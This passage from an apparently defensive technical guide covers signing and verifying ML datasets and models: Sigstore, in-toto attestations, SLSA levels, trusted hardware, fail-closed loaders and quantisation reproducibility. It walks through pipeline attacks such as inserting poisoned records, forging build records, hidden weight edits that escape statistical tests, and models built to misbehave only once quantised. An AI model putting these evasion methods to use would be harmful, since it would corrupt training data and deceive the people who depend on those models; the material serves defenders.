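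Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest that a hub could act as the identity provider, since publishers already log in to upload files. This would make signing almost effortless, but it would weaken the protection in both Hugging Face examples. A fake organisation would have a genuine hub identity under the real company's name, and an intruder who controlled the hub's login system could sign as anyone. The real publisher might notice the entries in the log, though perhaps only after users had downloaded the files. A team worried about a compromised hub should require an identity from a different provider.

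### The argument for signing models and datasets

Meiklejohn and colleagues argued at ICML 2025 that users of open models have to take publishers' claims on trust, because nobody can verify the descriptions that publishers write. They also listed attacks and weaknesses that researchers have found, including more than a hundred instances of malware on Hugging Face and 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site. Some maintainers can change hundreds of models, so a single leaked token could affect many users.

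Meiklejohn and colleagues rely on detecting attacks more than preventing them. They do not expect model hubs to stop password theft or impersonation, because security specialists have not managed to do so in other fields. Certificate Transparency is a more realistic example, since it makes false certificates visible to the people they harm. If publishers log every signature and watch the log for ones they did not make, they can discover a false release. Users can also check that they received the same version as everyone else, which makes it harder to send one victim a different copy.

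A signature on a model doesn't show what the trainer put into it, so Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that trainers also publish a commitment to their training data. This is a single hash, similar to the root of a Merkle tree, that fixes the dataset without revealing it. The trainer can later prove that a particular record was or was not in the committed dataset, for example in a copyright dispute.

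Proving that a record is absent takes an extra step. If the trainer sorts the four toy leaves from the earlier Merkle tree into 12, 33, 45 and 80, it can prove that no record has the hash 40 by showing that 33 and 45 are neighbours. But this reveals those two hashes. Meiklejohn and colleagues avoid the problem by using a secret key to compute a random-looking position for each record, along with a proof that the position is correct. The trainer then only has to show that the missing record's position is empty. Each leaf also includes a random value to prevent guessing.

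In tests by Meiklejohn and colleagues, committing to 100 million records took 96 seconds, and making or checking one proof took tens of microseconds. The harder problem, which they acknowledge, is that a trainer could leave copyrighted records out of the commitment and still train on them. They suggest that a trusted regulator could examine the data, or that special hardware could compute the commitment during training, but leave both for future work.

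A proof of absence covers only exact copies. A trainer who resized an image before committing to it could truthfully prove that the original file was absent. Within one organisation, where the aim is only to detect tampering, the data lead can simply sign the Merkle root of the approved dataset.

### Maturity levels

The Coalition for Secure AI divides model signing into three levels of maturity. Applied to the example pipeline, they look like this:

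| Level | What signing establishes | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic artifact integrity | Who signed an artifact, and that it has not changed since | The supplier signs the raw files, and the data lead signs the approved manifest |
| 2. Signature chaining and lineage | Which other artifacts it came from | The signed record for the tokenised files includes the hash of the raw manifest |
| 3. Structured attestations, provenance and policy | How someone made it, with automatic rules about what to accept | Signed records of each step let the pipeline refuse data from an unapproved filter |

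Level 1 would detect an edit to the approved raw files but not the condition that the attacker added to the filter, because the team would sign the altered filter's output as if it were correct. Level 2 would link that output to the right raw files but might not identify the code that produced it. A team therefore needs level 3, which adds attestations about the steps, to cover its transformation logic.

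The Coalition for Secure AI also advises signing an artifact as soon as it is created, for the same reason that each step should hash its output as it writes the files. A second signature when training starts can still be useful as a record of who approved the data.

### Who signs today

According to the Coalition for Secure AI, every model that NVIDIA has published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025 has an OMS signature, which made NGC the first major hub to offer this at scale. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) cites a July 2025 post in which NVIDIA describes all its own NGC models as signed. Meiklejohn and colleagues were working with staff at Kaggle, another large hub, to add signing there.

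The figures for older methods are much lower. Hugging Face lets publishers sign their commits with GPG, a long-established tool for managing keys, but Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2% of models used it. Those studies predate OMS, so they don't measure its adoption. PyPI accepted similar signatures for Python packages until 2023, when it dropped them because few publishers used them and recipients could not verify many of them.

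Maven Central, a large collection of Java packages, requires signatures from everyone who publishes there. Its experience suggests that hubs can get publishers to sign by making signatures compulsory or automatic. But a signature protects only users who check it. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checks on downloaded models remain manual even though publishers such as NVIDIA now sign them.

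NVIDIA's signatures cover models, so a team that downloads public datasets should expect most of them to be unsigned. The team can make and sign its own manifest when it receives the files, but this protects them only from then on.

### Objections and replies

Key management is the best-supported objection to signing, given what happened at PyPI and Hugging Face. Publishers have to create key pairs, protect the private keys, distribute the public ones and replace the pairs after a theft. Sigstore's supporters reply that it removes most of this work. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) agrees that short-lived keys greatly reduce the burden, and cites usability studies in which developers' willingness to adopt signing depended heavily on how well it fitted into their existing work.

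The reply is convincing for keys, but the team now has to protect login accounts, watch the log and update the list of expected signers when someone leaves. It also depends on Sigstore's services whenever it signs. Checking depends on them less, because the signature file contains the log's proof and the recipient's program can work offline.

Signing adds little computing time to hashing, although some people object that it takes too much. Meiklejohn and colleagues measured it on nine open models ranging from 14 GB to 2.3 TB. Signing added 0.4 to 0.9 seconds after hashing, mostly spent contacting the log, and checking a signature added about 6 milliseconds. Hashing took far longer, up to 32 minutes for the largest model, but a team with an unsigned manifest has to do that anyway.

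A verifier can check a single signature over a whole model without loading the entire model into memory, because a hash function can read a file piece by piece. Red Hat claims that the entire model must be loaded. In Meiklejohn and colleagues' tests, signing never used more than 685 MB of memory.

Meiklejohn and colleagues also argue that the rapid change in AI tools is no reason to delay signing, because hubs can introduce it before every training framework supports it. This works for published files, but many files in a data pipeline never reach a hub, so the pipeline's team still has to add signing to each step.

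*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) argues that ordinary signing fits poorly with models that developers keep fine-tuning or assemble from several parts. Datasets that grow every night have a similar problem. A manifest reduces the computation needed, because the team hashes only the new file and then signs the updated list.

Approval is harder to speed up. If the nightly job signs each manifest automatically, the signature shows which job wrote the data, but not that anyone examined it. The team can let the job sign each manifest under its own identity and configure the training program to accept only versions that the data lead has also signed.

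## Linking the steps of a pipeline with signed records

Each pipeline step produces an attestation, which is a signed record of its input hashes, its code and settings, and its output hashes. The next step accepts only inputs that match the previous step's attestation. Attestations show which data records a step read and which script it ran, which a signed manifest doesn't show.

### A record for the filter step

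Two connected specifications provide a common format. in-toto's *Statement layer specification* covers the outer part, which lists the files that the record describes and their hashes. The inner part can follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, pronounced "salsa"), an industry specification for protecting software against tampering between the developer and the user. A shortened record for the example's filter step could look like this, with each hash cut to four characters:

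```
{
  "subject": [
    {"name": "filtered-manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "c4e1"}}
  ],
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "externalParameters": {"min_score": 0.5},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "parsed-manifest", "digest": {"sha256": "7b90"}},
        {"name": "filter.py",       "digest": {"sha256": "5d2a"}},
        {"name": "container-image", "digest": {"sha256": "e813"}}
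      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {"builder": {"id": "filter-service"}}
  }
}
```

The `subject` is the step's output. It contains one hash for the manifest of filtered files, instead of a hash for every file, to keep the record short. The `externalParameters` are settings that whoever starts the run can choose, and `resolvedDependencies` lists the parsed data, script and container image that the step used. The `builder` is the service that ran the step and signed the record.

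Before the labelling step starts, it makes four checks:

1. It verifies the record's signature against the filter service's public key.
2. It hashes the files it is about to read and compares the result with `c4e1`.
3. It compares the script, image and settings in the record with the approved ones.
4. It finds the parsing step's record and confirms that the output there is `7b90`.

The fourth check joins the records into a chain:

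| Step | Input | Script | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | 3f08 | 11ac | 7b90 |
| Filtering | 7b90 | 5d2a | c4e1 |
| Labelling | c4e1 | 28f3 | 90d7 |
| Tokenising | 90d7 | 6a4b | e852 |

If the training job's files hash to `e852`, the job can trace them up the table to `3f08`, the manifest of raw files that the data lead signed.

Linked records also make it possible to detect tampering after a skipped check. If an attacker edits the filtered files before labelling and nobody notices, the labelling step's record still contains the hash of the altered files. The training job can compare that hash with the one recorded for the filter's output and find the mismatch weeks later, even if the attacker has since restored the original files.

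Linking steps with signed records works only if each step records everything it read. SLSA does not fully require this. According to in-toto's *package v1*, the format's documentation for programmers, the list of dependencies need only be a best effort, even at SLSA's highest current build level. A data team should therefore set its own rule, such as rejecting any filter record that lacks the input manifest, script, configuration, lock file or image.

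### The in-toto layout

Matching hashes show that the records are consistent with each other, but not that the pipeline ran the steps the team intended. To check the steps, in-toto uses a layout, a signed file that specifies the allowed steps and signers in advance. In the example, the data lead would write and sign the layout.

As in-toto's *Metadata Model* explains, a layout contains the steps in their expected order, the public keys of the people or services that may perform them, an expiry date, and any inspections, which are commands the verifier runs at the end. The layout's entry for the filter step could contain:

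| Field | Value for the filter step |
|---|---|
| Permitted signers | The filter service |
| Number of signers required | One |
| Expected command | `python filter.py --config filter.yaml` |
| Input rules | Data must match the parsing step's output, the script and configuration must match the approved versions, and nothing else may be present |
| Output rules | The step may create files in the filtered folder and nowhere else |

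in-toto rules compare one step's files with another's, so the approved script also has to come from a step. The team can add an approval step in which a reviewer signs a record containing the hash of each approved script.

When the filter runs, the in-toto recording tool writes a link, which is in-toto's form of attestation. The link contains the command, the hashes of the files before and after, the program's printed output and its exit code, and can include details of the environment. The verifier then compares the links with the layout. Software projects usually do this once, on the finished product. A data team would do it before training, and could also check the completed part of the chain before each step.

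An in-toto layout can accept altered files if a step's rules lack a final "disallow" rule. in-toto applies the rules in order, and each rule that succeeds removes the files it covers from a list. A match rule that finds the wrong hash leaves the file on the list, and verification fails only if a later rule disallows it. The layout's expected command gives little protection, because in-toto only warns when the actual command differs, and an attacker could install a different program under the name `python`. The hashes of the script and image are better evidence of what ran.

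The layout in in-toto's *Layout Creation Example* expires after four months. Expiry limits how long an attacker can use an old layout that still lists a former employee's key, but the pipeline stops if nobody renews the layout in time.

### The SLSA levels

SLSA's levels describe how hard a service makes it to forge the records it signs. SLSA (2025) released version 1.2, the current version, in November 2025. Its Build track, which covers how a service turns source code into a package, has four levels. SLSA's *Build* defines them for software, so the last column below is an extension to data:

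| Level | Requirement | Main protection | What the filter step would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | A record of how the build happened | Against mistakes | A log of inputs, script and outputs, which an attacker could easily forge |
| Build L2 | A hosted service creates and signs the record | Against tampering after the build | A shared service that runs the filter and signs the record |
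| Build L3 | The service also isolates runs and protects the signing key | Against tampering during the build | A service in which neither the filter script nor any other job can reach the key or affect the run |

At L2 and above, the service has to generate the contents of the record. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* exempts only the output hash, which may come from the machine running the job. This exemption is risky for a data pipeline because an attacker who controls that machine could submit the hash of a poisoned dataset and receive a valid signature on it. The service should compute the output hash itself, after the job has lost access to the files.

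A SLSA Build level covers one artifact, not the inputs it was made from. Tokenised files could meet Build L3 even if the earlier parsing step ran on somebody's laptop and left no record. SLSA suggests applying the levels separately to each dependency, which in a pipeline means judging every step.

Version 1.2 also added a Source track, which covers how people write, review and store code. Its second level concerns the code's history and provenance, and its third requires the repository to enforce the organisation's technical controls continuously. These levels matter for the filter because the build record can show that approved code ran, but not how that code was approved.

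SLSA has two more tracks that are still drafts, a Build Environment track for detecting tampering with the machines that run builds and a Dependency track for outside packages. The Dependency track requires an organisation to record the checks it applied to those packages, but does not prescribe particular scans or a waiting period for new releases. A team could therefore satisfy it while accepting packages minutes after publication, although the record would show this.

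### Four attacks on the example

Suppose the team has the chain of signed records and the layout described above. An attacker wants the training data to include the 250 records from example.org that the approved filter drops.

**A file altered in storage.** The filter runs correctly and records the hash of its output as `c4e1`. The attacker then adds the 250 records to one of the filtered files. When the labelling step hashes its input, it gets `f20b`, which doesn't match the hash the filter recorded, so the check fails.

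An attacker edits `filter.py` on the worker that will run it, after the worker has fetched the approved commit. The recording tool hashes the script and gets `b370`, which does not match the approved `5d2a`. The example record includes the script's own hash to catch this kind of edit. Build records often identify code only by its Git commit, and the commit identifier would not change when the attacker edits the fetched copy. The recording tool also has to run outside the attacker's control, because an altered script could report a false hash.

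The attacker leaves the filter alone and inserts an extra step after it, running a program that adds the 250 records and writes output `a66f`. Using a key stolen from the tokenising service, the attacker signs an accurate record of this step, with input `c4e1` and output `a66f`. The signed records now link up, so a pipeline that only checked whether each input was listed as the output in some signed record would accept the result. The layout prevents this because it requires the labelling step's input to match the filter's output, which is `c4e1` rather than `a66f`.

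Suppose an attacker compromises the build service that runs the filter and signs its records. The service runs the altered script, which produces output with the hash `a66f`, but signs a record that lists the approved script, `5d2a`. The checks still pass because the signature comes from the right key, the step is in the layout, and the input matches the parsing step's output. When the labelling step hashes its files, it gets `a66f`, which matches the record.

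| Attack | Comparison that fails | Expected | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| File altered in storage | Labelling input with filter output | c4e1 | f20b |
| Script altered on the worker | Recorded script with approved script | 5d2a | b370 |
| Extra step | Labelling input with filter output, as the layout requires | c4e1 | a66f |
| Compromised build service | None | – | – |

On the last row, the documentation for an older version of the SLSA record format states that "there is no option but to trust the builder". The SolarWinds attackers exploited this kind of trust. According to SLSA, they installed an implant on the company's build platform that inserted malicious behaviour during each build.

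### The Ultralytics compromise

An attacker can get a valid record for a malicious file without taking over the whole build service. On 4 December 2024, an attacker published to PyPI a malicious version of Ultralytics, an AI library with almost 60 million downloads at the time. According to a summary quoted in Schneier's *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack*, the package downloaded a program that mines cryptocurrency. The summary also attributes the break-in to a known type of weakness in the project's scripts for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and publishes software automatically. The attacker used this weakness to enter the project's build system.

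Four malicious versions appeared in two rounds. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) explains that the project used Trusted Publishing, which gives the build workflow a short-lived credential for each release instead of a permanent password. The workflow also published a signed attestation with each release.

In the first round, the malicious packages went through the project's real workflow and received genuine attestations. Investigators later found that the attacker had targeted a cache of files that the workflow kept to speed up later builds. A user who checked the attestation would have found the right project and workflow and a valid signature, even though the build had used files that nobody had approved.

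For the second round, the attacker used an old, unrevoked PyPI password that was still available to the workflow. These packages had no attestations and no matching activity in the source repository.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacker published | Through the project's real workflow | With an old password |
| Attestation | Valid | Missing |
| Would a rule requiring an attestation from the workflow have blocked it? | No | Yes |

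The last row describes what such a rule could have done. PyPI wrote in 2024 that installation tools did not yet record where a package's releases normally came from. It expected attacks like the second round to become less effective once the tools did.

Even in the first round, the records showed investigators that the packages had been published through the workflow and not with a stolen password, so the malicious code must have been in the repository or entered during the build. PyPI says this considerably reduced the scope of the attack that investigators had to consider. Martin-Jones adds in *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support* that responders could audit the malicious activity while it was still going on.

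The cache also shows why a complete list of inputs matters. If the record had contained a hash for every cached file, the comparison would have failed for users who knew the right values, but outside users could hardly have known them. Building each release from an empty folder is simpler, and PyPI advises publishers not to share caches during release builds. Likewise, if the filter step reuses quality scores from an earlier run, someone who can change the stored scores can let the 250 records through while the script, settings and input data all match.

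### Defences against false records

Build L3 requires **isolated builders**, which means the service must stop runs from influencing one another, even within the same project, and keep the signing key away from the steps that users define. A cache that one run can poison for the next breaks the first requirement. Isolation would also stop an altered labelling script from signing a false filter record. It does not protect against somebody who controls the service itself, such as a dishonest administrator.

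**Trusted hardware** can give the team evidence about the service's own software. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a computer whose memory the rest of the machine cannot read or change, including the operating system outside it. For the filter step it would work like this:

1. The processor hashes the software it loads into the protected area. This hash is the measurement.
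2. The filter service, now running inside, creates a key pair for signing records.
3. The processor signs a report containing the measurement and the new public key, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for.
4. The labelling step checks the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the approved one. Only then does it accept records signed with the new key.

In the fourth attack, the attacker replaced the service's software with a version that produces false records. That version would have a different measurement, so the labelling step would reject its records. But the measurement, like an image digest, does not cover a script that the software fetches after it starts, so the software has to hash `filter.py` and include the hash in its record.

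The team also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. The hardware does not check whether an approved program is any good. The draft Build Environment track calls for similar evidence, including a comparison of the build machine's starting state with known good values.

**Independent re-execution** compares the results of two services that run the same step. A second service, with different administrators and keys, runs the approved script on input `7b90` and gets `c4e1`, while the compromised service reported `a66f`. The team can require two signers for the filter step in the layout, since in-toto rejects a step when its signers report different files. An attacker then has to compromise both services. A mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which service's result is false, so somebody still has to investigate.

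Re-execution is probably the better choice for parsing, filtering and tokenising, because these steps take relatively little compute to repeat and comparing the results detects tampering however the attacker altered the output. Trusted hardware makes more sense for steps that the team cannot repeat exactly, such as model training, or where an outside provider must not see the data. Isolation is worth having in either case, because without it a single compromised job can forge records for all the others.

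### The Atlas framework from Intel Labs

*Atlas* (2025), by Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel Labs, describes a research framework that combines signed records with trusted hardware across a model's whole life. The framework is for teams that pay outside companies to process data or train models. It is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name.

Atlas has three main components:

| Component | What it does |
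|---|---|
| Attestation client | Runs at the outside provider, hashes every artifact that enters or leaves a pipeline, and signs a record of each transformation |
| Transparency log | Stores the records and the reference values, which the paper calls golden values, in Merkle trees that allow only additions |
| Verification service | Checks artifacts for the pipeline and for the people who use the model |

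The pipeline's code runs inside a TEE, and the client signs its records with a key that the TEE generates. Each record also contains the hash of the record behind every input, so the records form a chain similar to the one in the example. When an artifact arrives, the verification service first checks the signatures and compares the artifact with its reference value. It then checks the hardware evidence about the system that made the artifact. Finally, it follows the chain back as far as the user's policy requires.

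The design treats the providers, the hubs that distribute files and the artifacts' producers as possible attackers who may work together. It assumes that the log's operator, the verifiers and the model's users are trustworthy, that the hardware and cryptography have no known weaknesses, and that participants manage their keys properly. It does not cover physical attacks on the machines or side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing.

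Trust in the log's operator matters most for detecting tampering, because an operator who records a false reference value in the log can make an altered dataset pass verification.

Spoczynski and colleagues built a prototype on Kubeflow, a common system for running machine learning pipelines, using Intel's TDX hardware and an extended version of Sigstore's Rekor log. They tested it on two fine-tuning pipelines, one for BERT, an older language model, and one for BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. The reranker pipeline used versions based on two different 2-billion-parameter models.

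Training took less than 8% longer in all tests, and most of the added time was spent generating records. For the ten-day training run in the example, 8% would be about 19 hours. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, but storing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half.

The paper calls these measurements preliminary and does not report running times, dataset sizes or the number of runs. Its security analysis relies on argument and includes no trial attacks. For convenience, the prototype puts the verification code in the same component as the attestation client. A real deployment should separate the two, because the design assumes that verifiers can be trusted but providers cannot.

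The results are of little use for estimating the overhead in a filter step. A simple filter does far less computation per gigabyte than training does, so hashing and record-keeping could take up a larger share of its running time. However, filters often run on ordinary processors, which have better hardware support for attestation. Spoczynski and colleagues report that support for attesting graphics processors, which most training and many labelling models need, was still a problem.

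### When a signed model is not the one that runs

A pipeline can continue after training. Many people run language models on their own computers in a quantised form, which stores each weight with fewer bits, often about 4 instead of 16. The original developer may sign the full model, but usually somebody else converts it. The converted file has a different hash, so the developer's signature can't verify it, just as a signature on raw data can't verify the filtered data.

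*What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, published in October 2026, measures how often an outsider could close the gap by repeating the conversion. Its authors, Liu and Tsai, took the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that offer GGUF files, a format used by the program llama.cpp. Two contained no model weights, which left 198. For each one, they checked whether four things were available:

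- the full-precision weights
- the version of the conversion program
- the calibration file, if the converter had used one, which tells the program which weights matter most
- the build environment, such as the compiler and type of processor

None of the 198 repositories provided everything, because all of them lacked a record of the build environment. For 148, the only thing missing was the record of the program version and environment. The GGUF format has no field for the environment, so this result is less serious than it sounds. Liu and Tsai acknowledge this, and also searched the descriptions that publishers write for each model. Nineteen gave the llama.cpp release, but none gave the compiler, processor type or relevant arithmetic setting for the conversion.

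They then tried to reproduce eight converted files from four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most:

| Information used | Files reproduced exactly |
|---|---|
| The published description, weights and calibration file | 1 of 8 |
| The same, plus two missing details, on an x86 processor | 7 of 8 |
| The same, plus two missing details, on an Arm processor | 5 of 8 |

One missing detail was the list of which parts of the model the publisher had stored at which precision. The description gave only the name of a standard preset, although the list was in the converted file's header. The other missing detail was a compiler setting that controls whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. This tiny rounding difference can change how the program scales a group of weights, and therefore the stored values.

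So someone who knew or guessed the right settings could reproduce most of these files, and the 0 in 198 measures record-keeping. However, the trial covered only eight files, all from one publisher and related model families.

A separate problem was that Liu and Tsai could not reproduce the calibration file exactly. When they regenerated it from the same model and text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, but converting the model with the new file changed 141 of its 335 tensors, the blocks of numbers that make up the model. An outsider therefore needs the original calibration file to reproduce the conversion, and the record must include that file's hash.

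If a verifier tolerates small differences in converted models, an attacker may be able to hide edits among them. Liu and Tsai tested this by altering converted models and looking for statistical signs of the changes. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make about 2 million small, evenly spread edits, nearly 0.2% of the quantised weights they examined, that didn't stand out from normal variation between computers.

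A more targeted attack needed far fewer changes. It slightly altered the numbers that represent a single word, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". None of the three statistical tests detected the alteration. The attack worked on two of the three prompts tested, which is enough to show that a tolerance based on these tests is unsafe.

Checking random pieces of the model does not solve the problem either. If an attacker alters 100 of the 27 million blocks in a 7-billion-parameter model, a verifier must recompute about 810,000 blocks for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. With an ordinary hash of the original model, the verifier must also download all 14 GB of it to confirm that the inputs are genuine, so repeating the whole conversion makes more sense.

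The proposed remedy is for whoever converts the model to sign a record containing the hash of the full-precision weights, the exact conversion recipe, the hash of the calibration file, the build environment, and the tokeniser and templates. Independent rebuilders repeat the conversion and publish signed results in a log that nobody can edit undetected. Users can then check those results without repeating the conversion themselves.

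This depends on honest rebuilders getting identical files. In the paper's tests, llama.cpp's default settings produced identical files on both platforms for only one of four formats. With the rounding setting fixed, all four matched. The change made the model's predictions 0.06% worse on a standard measure, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. A proposal to make the fixed setting the default was still open in September 2026. The tests covered conversion on ordinary processors, so methods that use graphics processors may need trusted hardware instead.

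The record cannot show that the original model was safe. Researchers have built full-precision models that behave normally until somebody quantises them, and an honest conversion of such a model would pass every comparison. A converter could also choose a harmful calibration file, and the record would show only which file it was.

The same issue arises if a data team converts a labelling model to a smaller version to save money. The developer's signature covers the model the team downloaded, but the converted model produces the labels. The team should add the conversion to its layout as a step that takes the signed model as input, and require the labelling step to load the file that the conversion produced.

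## Enforcing the check and handling a mismatch

Detecting an altered file doesn't keep it out of training if the job starts whatever the result of the check. Suppose the training job in the example compares its 1,000 tokenised files with the signed manifest on day 30, finds that one differs, logs the mismatch and starts training anyway. If an engineer reads the log on day 33, the model has already trained for three days on a dataset that includes the altered file. If nobody reads it, the model goes into service on day 50.

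Several common tools work this way by default. A Mirantis cloud product checks whether container images have a trusted signature, but its default mode, "warn", only logs a warning and lets untrusted images run, according to *Container images signing and validation*. Google Cloud's *Continuous validation overview* describes a service that keeps logging a violation for as long as the offending containers run, but does not stop them. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation*, the standard dataset-loading function can check the SHA-256 hashes of downloaded files, but does not do so by default.

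A log-only check still gives investigators a record they will need later, and a team introducing verification can log mismatches for two weeks to find files that have no reference value yet. The team should set the enforcement date before this trial starts, or the trial may never end.

### A loader that fails closed

A check fails closed if it lets the job continue only after a successful comparison. A mismatch, a missing manifest, an unknown signer and a crash in the checking code all stop the job. A check that fails open lets the job continue in some of these cases, so an attacker may be able to get past it by deleting the manifest, which is much easier than forging a signature on one.

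The simplest place for the check is the data loader, the part of the training program that reads the files:

```
def verified_files(manifest_path, expected_version):
    # read_signed stops the job if the signature is missing or invalid
    manifest = read_signed(manifest_path, signer=DATA_LEAD)
    if manifest.version != expected_version:
        stop("unexpected dataset version")

    for entry in manifest.files:
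        data = read_once(entry.path)
        if sha256(data) != entry.sha256:
            stop("mismatch in " + entry.path)
        yield parse(data)        # the same bytes, still in memory
```

The loader opens only the files on the manifest, has no option to skip the check, and passes each file to the training job only after checking it. If file 417 has changed, the job stops with the model trained only on verified files, and the team can restore the file and continue from that point.

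The `stop` function has to end the whole job. Loaders for web data often catch errors and skip the file, because web downloads always include some broken files. If the same error handling catches a hash mismatch, the job silently skips file 417. An attacker could then remove chosen data, such as most of the trucks in Dahme's recordings, by damaging the files that contain it.

Hashing the data once adds about 0.2% to the ten-day training run. If the job reads the data three times and checks it each time, the checks still add less than 1%.

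### Enforcement outside the job

Anyone who can edit the training script can delete the check from the loader, so the team also needs a rule that the script cannot override. One option is to enforce the rule in the workflow engine, such as Airflow or Kubeflow, which starts each pipeline step in order. The team adds a verification task before each step, and the engine starts the step only if the task succeeds. However, engines usually have a setting that starts a step even if the previous task failed, and an engineer can often start a step by hand.

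Access rights can keep training jobs from reading data that was never checked or was changed after the check. The team creates a folder that only the verification service can write to, and makes it the only data folder that the training account can read. The service copies each file into the folder, checks the copy and deletes it if the hash is wrong. The training account should get access only after the service has finished, so that even a job somebody starts by hand can't read unverified data. This setup needs another terabyte of storage and makes the verification service a more attractive target for attackers.

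An attacker may also be able to replace the container image, which usually contains the loader, with one that omits the check. Trend Micro found more than 8,000 exposed registries (MITRE ATLAS case AML.CS0028), and about 70% of them allowed uploads, which suggests that many attackers would have the opportunity. Anyone could also download the AI models in the registries without a password. In *Silent Sabotage*, Oliveira and Fiser count 1,453 of these models, almost half of them in the ONNX format.

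These figures measure exposure and don't show that anyone altered a model. Trend Micro describes the case as based on a real attack, but MITRE classifies it as an exercise, and Oliveira and Fiser write that they simulated the attack. MITRE gives the date as September 2023, but Trend Micro describes 8,000 registries as double the number observed in 2023, so the count is probably more recent.

Naming the image by digest keeps an attacker's upload out of the pipeline, and on Kubernetes an admission rule can require it. The rule checks each request to create a pod (a group of containers) before the pod starts. In *AI-BOM at Admission*, Mikhalev (2026) published rules for Kyverno, a policy program, that admit model weights only from an internal registry, by digest, with the operator's signature and a signed AI bill of materials. In his setup, the cluster refused a correctly signed model because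 its bill of materials listed a licence that the site doesn't allow. A data team could write a similar rule that refuses a labelling job unless the filter step has a signed record.

Kubernetes can pass each request to an outside checking service, called a webhook, and wait for its answer. Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* describes two policies for when the webhook crashes or takes too long. Under `Fail`, the default, Kubernetes refuses the pod. Under `Ignore`, it lets the request continue, so an attacker who overloads the webhook could start an unverified pod. The rule must exempt the webhook's own pods, or the webhook might be unable to restart after a crash. Only a few administrators should be able to create pods under that exemption.

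Kubernetes waits 10 seconds by default, and at most 30, for an admission check to finish. One core hashes 15 GB in 30 seconds, so an admission rule cannot check the terabyte of data in the example. The rule should check the signatures and digests, which are small, and the loader should hash the data.

Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* describes a tool that adds a temporary container to any pod created with a particular label. This container hashes the model files and checks their signature. If the check fails, the main container never starts. The underlying program signs and verifies whole folders, so it should also work for a folder of training data.

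The check is optional because pods without the label start unverified, so a team that relies on the tool needs another admission rule to refuse them. Sigstore called the tool an alpha version at the time, and Red Hat now lists it in its software catalogue.

### The gap between check and use

In Sigstore's design, the temporary container finishes before the main one starts, and both read the model from the same shared storage. Someone who can write to that storage from another machine can replace a file after the check and before the main container opens it. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use gap, and for training data it can last for days.

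| Remedy | How it works | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Immutable storage | The storage refuses to change or delete a file for a set period | Some systems accept a new version under the same name, so the job must request the approved version |
| Content-addressed reads | The job requests a file by its hash instead of its name | The job must still hash what it receives, because the server could return something else |
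| Hashing while loading | The program reads the bytes once, hashes them and uses the same bytes | The program must not open the file again |

The pseudocode loader uses the last remedy, which suits the example because a 1 GB file fits easily in memory. If a file is too large for memory, the manifest can list a hash for each piece so that the loader can check one piece at a time. Immutable storage is a useful addition because it prevents the change, while the other two only detect it.

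Many loaders convert the data to a faster format on the first run and cache the converted copy for later runs. If the team verifies only the original files but the job reads the cached copy, an attacker can edit that copy without the check detecting it. The loader should either hash the copy as well or delete it after each run.

*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 paper by Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs, warns at length about the gap between checking a file and loading it. But its sample loader reads a model file to hash it, then opens the same path again to load it. The loader also marks the file as verified without comparing the hash with a reference value, and it checks signatures only if the user supplies keys. The sample shows only the main methods, so the full program may do more, but a team that copied the sample as printed would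 accept an altered file.

### Hashing on graphics processors

Hashing data while loading it depends on the main processor handling the data. Some training systems send data straight from storage to the graphics processor (GPU), which is faster. *Sentry* and the Intel Labs paper propose hashing on the GPU instead, next to the program that uses the data.

Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry uses a Merkle tree for models, because the GPU can hash thousands of 8 KB blocks at once. A Merkle tree works less well for training data, because training jobs shuffle the records and the tree depends on their order. For datasets, Sentry instead uses a lattice hash, which adds up the hashes of the records. For example, if four records have the toy hashes 12, 45, 80 and 33, and we keep only the last two digits of the sum, the result is 70 in any order. If an attacker changes the third record and its hash becomes 27,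 the result is 17. Sentry keeps a separate sum for each supplier, so one shuffled batch can contain records from several suppliers.

Addition avoids the cancelling problem of XOR, but the sum has to be long. Sentry's sum is 64 bytes, while Folly, the software library whose method it follows, uses at least 2,048 bytes. With a short sum, an attacker who can alter many records can look for harmless-looking changes that cancel out the harmful ones. For an attacker who can alter 32,768 records, a method published by David Wagner in 2002 would need roughly 2^47 steps against Sentry's sum, which a data centre could carry out. A team that adopts this approach should use the longer sum.

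| | *Sentry* | Intel Labs scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | Merkle tree or lattice hash | SHA-256 or SHA-384, with Merkle trees for large models |
| Tested on | Five models of 270 MB to 8.6 GB, 50,000 small images and 40,000 short texts | No named models or datasets; the design covers models from 1 GB to over 100 GB |
| Speed compared with an ordinary processor | Models: 1.1 to 30 times faster with SHA-256 on the main test GPU, up to 269 times with SHA-3. Datasets: up to 180 times | Claims seconds instead of minutes for 100 GB, but gives no timings |
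| What it trusts | The machines that sign and verify, and the system that issues keys | Intel's protected hardware, the GPU and a planned secure link between them |

Sentry's largest speedups partly reflect a slow baseline. The standard CPU method hashes a model as one long stream, while the GPU hashes many blocks in parallel. A 64-core CPU like the one in the test could also hash blocks in parallel, which would narrow the gap. The speedup is smaller with SHA-256 because modern CPUs have dedicated instructions for it.

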